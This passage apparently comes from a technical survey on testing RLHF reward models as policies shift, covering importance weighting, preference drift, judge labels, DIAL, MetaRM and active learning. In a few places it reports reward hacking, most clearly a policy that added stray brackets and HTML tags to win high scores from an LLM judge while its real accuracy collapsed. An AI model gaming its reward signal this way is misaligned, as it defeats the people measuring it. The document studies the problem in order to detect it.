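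The paper shows that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's true average win rate against the policy's responses. If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, all three have the same win rate and get the same score. Now suppose people's preferences stay the same, but the policy writes C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth of the time each. A and B are then compared mostly with C, and B wins 58% of its comparisons overall while A wins only 42%. The best-fitting scores therefore imply that B beats A 66% of the time, although two-thirds of people prefer A to B.

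The theorem generalises this. If a policy's best-fitting scores get the preference probability wrong for even one pair of responses, some other policy that can write the same responses has different best-fitting scores. The proof constructs that policy by making one response in the pair more common and all others less common. The old scores then no longer give the other response its true average win rate, so they can't be the best fit.

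A preference model, which reads both responses together, can represent the cycle. Its ideal output is the probability that people prefer one response to the other, which doesn't depend on how often a policy produces either one. The paper therefore suggests that preference models should depend much less on the policy that supplied their data, and that developers could keep improving one across rounds instead of starting over.

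This independence requires unlimited data, a model able to represent every preference exactly, and responses that the data-collecting policy could have written. The paper's experiments compare trained policies on a summarisation task and don't measure how accuracy changes across rounds. A developer could test the claim by training a reward model and a preference model on the same early rounds and comparing how much each model's accuracy drops on the next round.

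### Training on preferences that have changed

A preference model doesn't help when preferences drift, because the probabilities it learned are also out of date. Son and colleagues point out that ordinary training treats such changes as label noise. In several of their experiments, they gave older comparisons less weight, halving it for about every 14 time steps of age in data that covered 100 steps.

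One experiment simulated a sudden change by labelling public prompts and responses with one reward model up to a certain step and with another after it. When the change came late and affected most pairs, discounting old data improved accuracy by up to 20 points over ordinary training. When it affected 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods performed about the same. Another experiment gradually shifted the labels from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting gave accuracies above 60%, compared with around 55% for ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the change by itself, made little difference.

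Son and colleagues assigned pairs to time steps at random in their sudden-change experiments, so only the labels changed over time. In real rounds, the newest comparisons also contain the newest responses. If discounting old data improves accuracy on the latest round, covariate shift could be the reason, so the developer still needs to relabel old pairs to find out whether preferences have drifted.

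*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes reward models that adapt to previously unseen preferences, and shows in theory that recording how long people take to choose helps identify those preferences. Response times are easy to log, and they may also help in judging whether a reward model should learn a change in people's answers. Many of the participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. But they may also have been tired, in which case discounting old data would give the most weight to their least careful answers.

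## Estimating accuracy on a new policy with few or no new labels

The tests so far all need labelled comparisons from the new round. By the time those arrive, the developer has often finished training the next policy against the old reward model. An earlier estimate of the reward model's accuracy would help the developer decide whether to go ahead with that training. The developer can get one by reweighting the old comparisons to resemble the new policy's responses, paying people to label a few fresh pairs, or having a stronger model label them. Some researchers instead adapt the reward model to the new responses without labels, but the developer still has to check whether that worked.

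### Reweighting old comparisons

Suppose the old policy writes 80% short answers and 20% long ones, the new policy writes 40% short and 60% long, and their answers are otherwise alike. A short answer is then half as likely under the new policy as under the old one, and a long answer is three times as likely. A pair's weight is the product of these ratios for its two answers.

| Pair | Share under old policy | Weight | Share under new policy | Reward model accuracy |
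|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 64% | 0.25 | 16% | 74% |
| One of each | 32% | 1.5 | 48% | 68% |
| Both long | 4% | 9 | 36% | 58% |

The reward model's ordinary held-out accuracy on the old pairs is 71.4%. With the weights, the accuracy is 65.4%, which is what it would be on the new policy's pairs.

The same works for individual responses. The probability of drawing prompt x and responses a and b, with a given label, is

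P(x) · π(a|x) · π(b|x) · P(label | x, a, b),

where π(a|x) is the policy's probability of writing a in reply to x. Dividing this probability under the new policy by its value under the old one cancels the first and last factors, which leaves the importance weight

w = [π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)] × [π_new(b|x) / π_old(b|x)].

The estimated accuracy is the total weight of the held-out pairs that the reward model gets right, divided by the total weight of all held-out pairs.

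Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that weighting each validation error in this way gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error on future data. The proof covers any model and any measure of error, including the share of wrong answers. In one simulation, they fitted straight lines to data with a single input variable, whose typical value moved from 1 in training to 2 in testing. The settings chosen by weighted validation had an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for those chosen by ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best possible choices.

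### What the weights assume

The developer needs the probability of each response under the policy version that wrote it, at the sampling settings used. This is easiest to save when the policy writes the response. Text that people have edited usually has no known probability. Estimating the old and new densities separately is a poor substitute when the data has many dimensions, according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, 2007), which estimates their ratio directly.

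The old policy must also have been able to write whatever the new one writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that language models give every possible response some probability, so this condition holds in principle. It fails if the developer sampled from the old policy with a cut-off that excludes unlikely words.

The prompts must come from the same distribution, or P(x) doesn't cancel. This is a problem for long conversations, where the prompt includes the policy's own earlier replies. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that an exact correction for policy training needs one ratio for how likely each policy was to reach the current point and another for how likely it was to write what comes next. Many practical methods use only the second ratio.

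Finally, people must judge any given pair the same way they did when the old labels were collected, because weights based on the responses can't correct for preference drift. If a rule chose which pairs to label, the weights must also account for each pair's chance of selection.

### Why the weights fail on long texts

When a few pairs have very large weights, the estimate depends almost entirely on them. The effective sample size measures this as roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same precision. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example with short and long answers, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 4, so 10,000 pairs are about as precise as 2,500 equally weighted ones.

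For real responses, the logarithm of the weight is a sum of many small terms, one for each token, so a normal distribution is a reasonable first approximation. Let its variance be s². Weights must average 1 under the old policy, which fixes the mean of the log weight at −s²/2. The average squared weight is then

exp(2 · (−s²/2) + 2s²) = exp(s²),

and the effective sample size of n pairs is about n · exp(−s²). *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes how far a policy has moved from the reward model's training data with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight minus 1.

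Under the same approximation, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is s²/4 nats per response. This gives the following figures for 10,000 pairs:

| s | KL divergence per response | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 nats | 7,788 |
| 1 | 0.25 nats | 3,679 |
| 2 | 1 nat | 183 |
| 3 | 2.25 nats | about 1 |

One nat is a small change, since a 100-token response reaches it when each token's probability typically shifts by only about 15%. If responses were 400 tokens long and each token shifted as much, s would be 4, and a single pair would probably dominate the estimate. Dong and colleagues quoted a divergence of about 25 nats for Anthropic's policies, which corresponds to s = 10, and no realistic dataset is large enough for that.

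The computed effective sample size can be misleadingly high, because the pairs with the largest weights may be missing from the data. The average weight before rescaling is a useful check. If it is far below 1, the old data lacks the kind of response that the new policy mostly writes.

The weights also tend to be largest for the hardest pairs. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a policy that has fully optimised its reward minus a KL penalty is an exponential tilt of its starting policy. Its probability of writing a response is the starting policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt, where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The largest weights therefore go to pairs in which both responses score highly for their prompt. Bai and colleagues found lower accuracy on high-scoring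 pairs, and the old data contains few of them.

Researchers often stabilise the weights by capping them or raising them to a power η between 0 and 1. The power reduces s to ηs, so with s = 10 and η = 0.1 the effective sample size rises to 37% of the pairs. But the result no longer estimates accuracy on the new policy. In the normal approximation, the weighted data lies only a fraction η of the way from the old policy to the new one.

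### Retraining a reward model with weights

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the same weights in training instead of testing. Its method, OCRM, works in stages and needs no new labels:

1. Train a reward model on pairs from the starting policy, then train the policy against it.
2. Calculate how likely each old response is under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the old pairs with the resulting weights.
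3. Continue training the policy against the new reward model. The KL penalty now keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of the starting one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. For each task, the starting policy generated 278,496 pairs of responses, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, labelled the better response in each pair. The experiments also measured how often the gold model scored the trained policy's responses above the dataset's reference responses. Ordinary training here means PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or a variant called GRPO for the largest model.

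| Task and policy | Ordinary training | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM did better in every row, and its advantage was much larger on summaries than on chatbot requests. The first row is an average over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other rows come from single runs. Training Pythia 1B took 653 minutes with three stages, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary training.

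### Did the weights produce the gains?

The paper's explanation is that weighting makes the reward model more accurate on the new policy's responses, but all its main language model experiments raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair with a log ratio of 50, which the new policy is e^50 times as likely to write as the old policy, would get a weight of e^0.05, or about 1.05. The experiments also divided by a mixture of the two policies instead of the old one alone, which caps the weight at 10 before the power is applied and at 1.002 afterward. Nearly all the variation therefore comes from slightly reducing the weight of pairs that the new policy is unlikely to write. If log ratios stay between −50 and 50, using such weights for testing could change an accuracy of 70% by only about one point.

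Stronger weights did not help. Without the mixture, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, while ordinary training gave 64.4%. At 0.03, the weighting is substantial, since a log ratio of 50 yields a weight of 4.5, yet the win rate was no higher than at 0.001. If the weights caused the improvement, the win rate should depend on them more clearly.

A separate single-seed test on summaries with Pythia 1B removed parts of the method:

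| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value network and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, with only the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Two stages gained 9.0 points, of which 7.9 came from changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. A third stage added another 3.1 points, but this could come from longer training or a further change of reference.

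Later results make the KL reference look even more important. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested these resets without retraining the reward model, on the same summarisation task and with the same gold model. Resets raised GRPO's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, but did not help Qwen 1.5B (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). The 68.5% also suggests that the earlier paper's 47.3% baseline for Pythia 2.8B was weak, perhaps because its KL penalty had not been tuned.

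Ackermann and colleagues explain the gains differently. They sampled responses from the policy during training, labelled them with the gold model and measured the reward model's loss. After each reset, the policy's score rose quickly and then levelled off, and the loss fell as training continued. The reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved towards responses that the reward model scored more accurately. Accuracy on the current policy can therefore improve without new labels or retraining the reward model.

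Retraining the reward model on the same pairs without importance weights, while keeping the KL resets, would isolate the effect of the weights. Retraining could help even without them, because a new reward model may make different mistakes from the one the policy has learned to exploit. The original paper doesn't include this control, and it reports reward model accuracy on the new policy only for its two-dimensional toy problem, where it used the full weights. OCRM may be a good way to train a policy, but its language model results are little evidence that importance weights correct a reward model for the new policy or that they could estimate the reward model's accuracy on that policy.

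### Labelling a small random sample

At s = 2, 10,000 old comparisons are about as informative as 183 fresh ones, but only if all of them were held out from training. If only 2,000 were held out, they would be equivalent to about 37 fresh comparisons. The developer could still test on all 10,000 by retraining the reward model several times, holding out a different part of the data each time. Labelling 200 pairs from the new policy is simpler and avoids the assumptions about sampling probabilities, overlap and unchanged judgements.

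The developer draws prompts at random from those planned for the next stage of training, samples two responses to each from the new policy, and has people label the pairs under the current instructions. With 200 labels, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the 60% in the running example from the 71% on the previous round, but too large to detect a drop of two or three points. The developer can repeat the test on a checkpoint partway through policy training, while there is still time to stop the training.

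The sample must be random. If the developer labels only pairs that look suspicious, the measured accuracy will apply to those pairs and not to the policy's usual output.

### Labels from a stronger model

A stronger language model can label thousands of pairs in the time people take to label a few hundred, but its choices may not match theirs. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used both GPT-4 and people to compare responses from different policies, with 100 prompts per test. On one set of harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 recorded 69 wins, 28 ties and 3 losses for the trained policy against the starting one, and people recorded 72, 22 and 6. The paper concludes that the two kinds of evaluation closely agree.

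But similar totals don't show that GPT-4 and people agreed on individual pairs. Totals of 69 and 72 wins out of 100 are possible even if both chose the trained policy on only 41 of the same prompts. Testing a reward model requires agreement on individual pairs, because each label determines whether one of the model's predictions counts as correct. The totals sometimes differed too. On summaries, the policy led one trained with DPO by 24 points according to GPT-4 and by 46 according to people, though with 100 prompts, some of the difference between those leads could be chance.

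Shared errors are a greater danger. Suppose a reward model picks the response people prefer 70% of the time and the judge does so 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

of pairs. If the reward model makes every mistake the judge makes, they agree on 90%, because the 20% of pairs that both get wrong count as correct. Sharing is likely when the judge also labelled the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* includes one such test, in which GPT-4.1 nano supplied the training labels and judged the final policies. Win rates rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages of OCRM. This confirms that the method works with a different source of preferences, but it can't reveal errors that the reward model learned from GPT-4.1 nano.

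When a judge supplies a policy's reward, the policy can also learn to produce wrong answers that the judge scores highly. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to score the answers. Although the judge was given the correct answer, one policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when it was trained without constraints. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell, and the policy was adding stray brackets and HTML tags. A much stronger judge would be harder to exploit, but a judge not used in training is safer for testing.

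Human labels on a random subset can correct for the judge's errors. Suppose a reward model agrees with the judge on 69% of 10,000 pairs, and people label a random 500 of them. On those 500, the reward model agrees with the judge on 70% and with people on 66%. The four-point difference estimates how much the judge overstates accuracy, and subtracting it from 69% gives a corrected accuracy of 65%. This removes the bias whatever the judge's errors are, but it may not be much more precise than using the human labels alone. If the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, the standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 for the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on 10%, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

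### Adapting a reward model without labels

Two methods are meant to make the reward model itself more accurate on the new responses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which trains on labelled pairs from a source, such as an old policy, and unlabelled responses from a target, such as a new one. One part of the model, the critic, learns to distinguish source from target using the model's internal representations. The rest is trained to make these representations indistinguishable to the critic while still predicting the source labels. The aim is for the features that separate good responses from bad ones in the source to do the same in the target.

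This worked well for some kinds of shift. When Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on English preference data and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as for models trained on labels in the target language. When the shift was from formal to noisy text, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%, compared with about 73% for models trained on target labels. When it was from short argument fragments to full student essays, the correlation with human scores reached only 0.58, compared with 0.86 for models trained on target labels.

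DIAL was also tested on policy shift, using prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. After each pass of policy training, DIAL adapted the reward model to the latest responses. The policy improved faster than one trained against a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. However, the experiment measured the policy's behaviour, not the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses.

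DIAL can match the wrong things. In Wu and Choudhury's example, a model learns to pick the one vegetable out of a group of fruit, then has to pick the one fruit out of a group of vegetables. The model could make fruit in one task look like vegetables in the other and still learn the rule "not fruit". Similarly, if a new policy's responses are better on average, making them indistinguishable from the old ones could hide some of the difference in quality.

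Dou and colleagues observe that a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt get closer as the policy trains. At each step, their method, MetaRM, temporarily adjusts the reward model to widen the gaps between its scores for several new responses. It then calculates the adjusted model's ordinary loss on old labelled pairs and uses the result to update the original model. The original model therefore learns more from old pairs that also help to separate the new responses.

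People's judgements of policies based on Llama 2 7B show improvement at first and then a decline. These are the percentages of wins against the starting policy:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48 | 63 | 72 | 68 | – |
| Helpfulness | 44 | 65 | 69 | 65 | – |
| Summaries | 54 | 57 | 63 | 77 | 69 |

Widening the gaps between scores doesn't necessarily make the rankings more accurate. The first adjustment uses no information about which new response is better, so the method can make the reward model more confident in a wrong ranking. If two responses are equally good, their scores should be close. Dou and colleagues found that MetaRM and ordinary training were about equally accurate on the original validation data, but that doesn't show how accurate either was on the new responses. In the fourth round on dialogue, the reward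 kept rising while the win rate fell, and Dou and colleagues still relied on GPT-4 or people to decide when to stop.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model as the policy changes, and reports better policies with little extra computation. This kind of reward model can score the same response differently after a policy update, so developers would need to retest it on each checkpoint they care about.

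### Choosing a method

A developer with a new policy and a limited labelling budget could proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the importance weights on held-out pairs, with their average and effective sample size. If the average is far from 1 or the effective size is below a few hundred, don't rely on the weighted accuracy.
2. If the weights look usable, try them on a past round. In the running example, weighting held-out pairs from round 2 towards the round 3 policy should bring the rounds 1–2 model's accuracy close to the 60% it later scored.
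3. Have people label at least 200 random pairs from the new policy, even if the weights passed both checks, because weighting can't detect a change in people's judgements.
4. If the decision needs more precision, or separate results for many topics, add labels from a judge that had no part in training. Use the human labels to measure and correct its errors.
5. If accuracy is too low, compare DIAL, MetaRM or weighted retraining with plain retraining on the same old data. Test each on new-policy pairs with human labels, and save some of those pairs for a final test of the winner.

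## Testing when comparisons are chosen by active learning

The tests described so far work best when the labelled pairs are a random sample of what the policy writes. Some developers instead use active learning, in which a model scores unlabelled pairs and people label only those expected to improve training most. This can reduce the number of labels needed, but it makes the labelled pairs unrepresentative even if the policy, prompts and labellers stay the same. A developer who sets aside a random 5% of these pairs for testing will therefore measure accuracy on an unrepresentative sample.

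### How active learning picks comparisons

Most methods score every pair in a pool, send the highest-scoring ones to labellers, retrain the model and repeat. The simplest score is uncertainty, which is highest when the reward model gives both responses about a 50% chance of winning. Many such pairs are near-ties on which people also disagree, so their labels are mostly noise.

Another approach is to train an ensemble of several reward models and pick the pairs on which they disagree. A common version, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), calculates how much information a label should provide about which of the models is right:

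expected information = H(average of the models' p) − average of the models' H(p),

where p is a model's predicted chance that the first response wins and H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

For example, if every model gives the first response a 50% chance of being preferred, the two terms are equal and the label's expected information is zero. If half the models give it 90% and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the expected information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Plain uncertainty sampling would rank these two pairs equally.

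### Why the chosen pairs make a biased test set

In an invented example, a pool of 10,000 pairs contains 8,000 easy ones and 2,000 hard ones. The developer labels 1,000 pairs for testing, chosen by a rule that favours hard pairs.

| Type of pair | Number in pool | Reward model accuracy | Number labelled | Number right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 55% | 900 | 495 | 2.22 |

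The reward model's true accuracy on the pool is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 55 = 75%. On the labelled pairs it gets 575 out of 1,000 right, or 57.5%. Nothing has changed between training and use, so the whole 17.5-point gap comes from how the labelled pairs were selected.

If the developer chose at random within each type, weights can correct the result. Each labelled easy pair stands for 8,000 / 100 = 80 pairs in the pool, and each labelled hard pair for 2,000 / 900 = 2.22. The weighted accuracy is

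(80 × 80 + 495 × 2.22) / 10,000 = 75%.

But this estimate depends almost entirely on the 100 easy labels. Five more errors on easy pairs would have lowered it by four points, while five more on hard pairs would have lowered it by only 0.1. The developer's 1,000 labels give a standard error of 3.2 points, about the same as 180 labels chosen at random. Choosing all 1,000 at random would have given a standard error of 1.4 points.

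Weighting fails completely if the rule always takes the highest-scoring pairs and these are all hard. The raw accuracy is then 55%, and weighting cannot recover the accuracy on easy pairs because no easy pair has a label. Easy pairs had zero chance of selection, so computing their weights would mean dividing by zero.

The bias can also change over time. As the reward model improves, an uncertainty rule keeps selecting pairs that are still difficult, so accuracy on the selected pairs may stay near 57% while accuracy on the pool rises. Like Phang and colleagues' filtered test sets, these pairs can also put the model used to select them at an unfair disadvantage.

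### Correcting the estimate

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for the general case, where the chance of selection can change after every label. Ordinary importance weights don't work here because a pair leaves the pool once someone has labelled it. Let N be the size of the pool, M the total number of labels, and q the probability, at step m, of picking the pair that was picked. Its weight is

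v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1)·q) − 1].

Under random selection, the m-th pair is picked from a pool of N with probability q = 1 / (N − m + 1), and every weight is 1. If 1,000 pairs are labeled from a pool of 10,000, and the first pair picked was twice as likely to be chosen as under random selection, its weight is about 0.55. The average of the weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the whole pool, provided every remaining pair has some chance of selection at each step.

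A developer can meet this condition by turning the scores into probabilities and sampling pairs with them, instead of always taking the top pairs, or by picking at random with a small probability and following the usual rule otherwise. If that small probability is 10%, about 100 of 1,000 labels come from random picks. Either way, the developer has to record q when choosing the pair, because reconstructing it later would require the old model and the exact contents of the pool.

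The weights correct only for how the pairs were selected. A reward model still has an advantage on pairs it trained on, so the test labels must stay out of training.

Farquhar and colleagues found that whether the same weights help in training depends on the model. Weighting improved linear regression, which can't fit every point and so needs the right balance between them. For neural networks that classified images, it made little difference or slightly worsened the results, even though it removed the bias. They explain that overfitting makes training loss too low, while hard examples make it too high, so the two errors partly cancel. This cancellation doesn't occur when testing a finished model. Developers can therefore reasonably train on the chosen pairs without weights, but they should use weights when testing on them.

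### Choosing test labels actively

Active selection can also be used to choose test examples. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) used the same weights but chose examples to estimate a model's loss as precisely as possible. Ideally, the chance of picking an example is proportional to the model's loss on it. That loss is unknown until the example is labeled, so they trained a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the first would go wrong.

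For image classifiers trained on 50,000 examples, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. The results depended heavily on the surrogate. In a test with only 250 training images, choosing a standard network's test examples by its own uncertainty worked worse than choosing them at random. An ensemble did better, partly because it identified examples that the network got wrong with high confidence.

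The most useful examples for training a model are not the most useful for testing it. BALD, which chooses pairs by expected information, avoids pairs with noisy labels because the model learns little from them, but errors on those pairs still count towards the model's accuracy. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, choosing test examples by expected information worked less well than choosing them by plain uncertainty.

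Active testing may help much less with preference data than with images. In the example above, the reward model is wrong on 20% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones. Picking pairs in proportion to these rates gives about 640 easy and 360 hard labels, and a standard error of 1.4 points, the same as random sampling. Even the best split, about 760 to 240, only reduces it to 1.3. Image classifiers are almost certainly right on many images, so a tester can label few of them. When people often disagree about which response is better, a reward model is almost certainly right on only a few pairs.

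### Data chosen for one model and used by another

Developers keep comparisons longer than they keep reward models, so data chosen for one model often ends up training another. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested how this affects text classification. They used four datasets, three kinds of model and three selection rules, and set aside a random 20% of each dataset for testing before selection began.

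Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases when the model that chose the data also trained on it, but in only 37.5% when a different model trained on it. On film reviews, for instance, one neural network scored 67.2% after training on random data and 65.1% after training on the same amount of data chosen by a simpler classifier. But for recognising names in text, the chosen data usually helped both models.

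These models are much older and smaller than current reward models, and two successive reward models built on the same language model may have more in common than the pairs tested here. The result is still a reason to check whether comparisons chosen using an earlier reward model help train a new one, especially after a change of base model.

Lowell and colleagues also point out that a developer can find out whether active learning has helped only by comparing it with random sampling, which requires the labels for randomly chosen examples that active learning was supposed to make unnecessary. An early comparison isn't enough, because a method that does well at first may do worse later.

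### Evidence from preference learning

The study closest to reward model testing is by Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They used real human comparisons of summaries and trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus to the BALD score for prompts unlike those already chosen. The pool contained 92,858 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, and the test set contained a separate 50,719. They also tested the models on unfamiliar material, using 2,284 comparisons of news summaries.

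BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same log-likelihood on the Reddit test set, and 68% fewer on the news summaries. Plain BALD was no better than random sampling on Reddit, partly because it repeated prompts. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, compared with nearly all in a BAL-PM batch. BAL-PM's reduction in labels was about the same with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

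However, Melo and colleagues also used 33,083 labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training. The savings exclude these labels and the test labels. Kossen and colleagues criticise this practice in active learning research generally, since a developer who can't afford to label randomly chosen training data can't afford to label a huge test set either.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, represent each pair of responses by the difference between their internal features in a language model. They pick the pairs whose differences point in directions that earlier comparisons have covered least. In one experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film reviews, with a separate 2,000 pairs for testing. A reward model trained on 5% of the data, chosen this way, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%.

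A second experiment used single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's data, with a training pool deliberately weighted toward close pairs. The reward model that acted as judge rated more than half of the pool's 8,000 pairs as near-ties, compared with about 43% of all available pairs. The 2,000 test pairs came from data without this adjustment. Active selection again gave higher accuracy than random sampling, and the resulting policy beat the random-sampling policy 60% to 40%. But the pool was designed to make random sampling wasteful, so the advantage would probably be smaller with an ordinary pool.

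Das and colleagues also prove that random sampling can leave a policy with a large error however many prompts there are. In their example, all prompts but one are alike. A random sample will probably miss the different prompt, and the reward model then ranks that prompt's two responses in the wrong order. The proof measures the policy by its worst prompt. The same reward model would have nearly perfect average accuracy, and a random test set would almost certainly miss the error too. A developer who cares about rare but serious failures therefore needs a targeted test for them as well as a random one.

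Two other studies chose data for direct preference optimisation, so they measured trained policies rather than the accuracy of a separate reward model. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) calculated an implicit reward from how much more likely the policy had become to write each response. They then picked the pairs with the largest reward gaps, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. They aimed to find pairs that the policy ranked confidently but wrongly, because these produce the largest corrections in training.

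GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged responses to 1,024 held-out prompts, and the results are averages over nine runs. These are the policies' win rates, against the starting model for film reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts:

| Task and number of labels | Random pairs | Pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% |
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% |
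| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% |

The batches chosen this way contained many confident errors, while predictions on random batches were spread more evenly. Testing on the chosen pairs would make the policy look more overconfident than it usually is. If a model's confidence were justified, the same rule would pick mostly easy pairs and make the model look too accurate. The direction of the bias depends on both the rule and the model.

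Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, chose prompts instead of existing pairs. They estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, and picked the prompts with the widest gap between optimistic and pessimistic estimates of how good the best response was. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels. On three datasets, they measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's, with each pair judged in both orders. On a fourth, a quiz, they measured how often the policy declined to answer questions it would have got wrong.

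Active selection generally beat random selection later in training, by more than 13% in the best cases. Mehta and colleagues describe the results as somewhat noisy because they could run each experiment only a few times.

Newer methods often build on D-optimal design, a statistical technique for choosing the set of measurements that most reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes several adaptations of it to preference data. Das and colleagues' rule is closely related, since it picks the pair that most improves the D-optimal criterion.

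### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, which chose pairs of responses while continually updating both models. It compared four ways of training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to about 200,000 choices:

- Offline: the starting policy writes all the responses. The reward model trains on the choices, and then the policy trains against it.
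- Periodic: after every 25,600 choices, a new reward model and policy train from the original starting point on all the data so far. The new policy writes the next set of responses.
- Online: both models update after every 64 choices. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two picked at random.
- Exploratory: this works like the online method, but an ensemble of 100 small networks estimates the reward model's uncertainty. The judge compares the two responses whose predicted chance of winning varies most across the ensemble.

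Both continually updated methods also add a small positive amount to every reward signal. Without it, the policy's performance eventually collapsed unless the researchers slowed training or went back to an earlier version.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices simulated the human judges. It converted its scores for two responses into a probability of preferring the first, then picked the first with that probability, so the simulated labels were noisy, as human ones are.

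The outcome measure was each policy's win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 prompts not used for training or tuning. Each policy wrote a new response to every prompt, and the same simulated judge gave the probability that it would prefer that response to the starting policy's. The exploratory method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in data efficiency. According to the paper, earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

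The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, in which a million choices would produce the same win rate as a billion under the offline method. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rates and extending it. For the offline method, the curve extends to about 5,000 times as much data as the experiment used, so the projection is much less certain than the measured tenfold gain.

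The tenfold gain comes only partly from choosing informative pairs. The exploratory method also benefits from fresh responses and frequent updates, while the offline policy's responses never change. The exploratory method also outperformed the online method, and that comparison is the better test of pair selection.

Selection didn't bias this test, because the evaluation prompts were a separate random sample. But the judge that supplied the training labels also scored the final policies, so the test couldn't reveal errors in that judge. The paper doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, so we can't tell whether the better policies came from a reward model that was more accurate in general or mainly on the responses that mattered during training.

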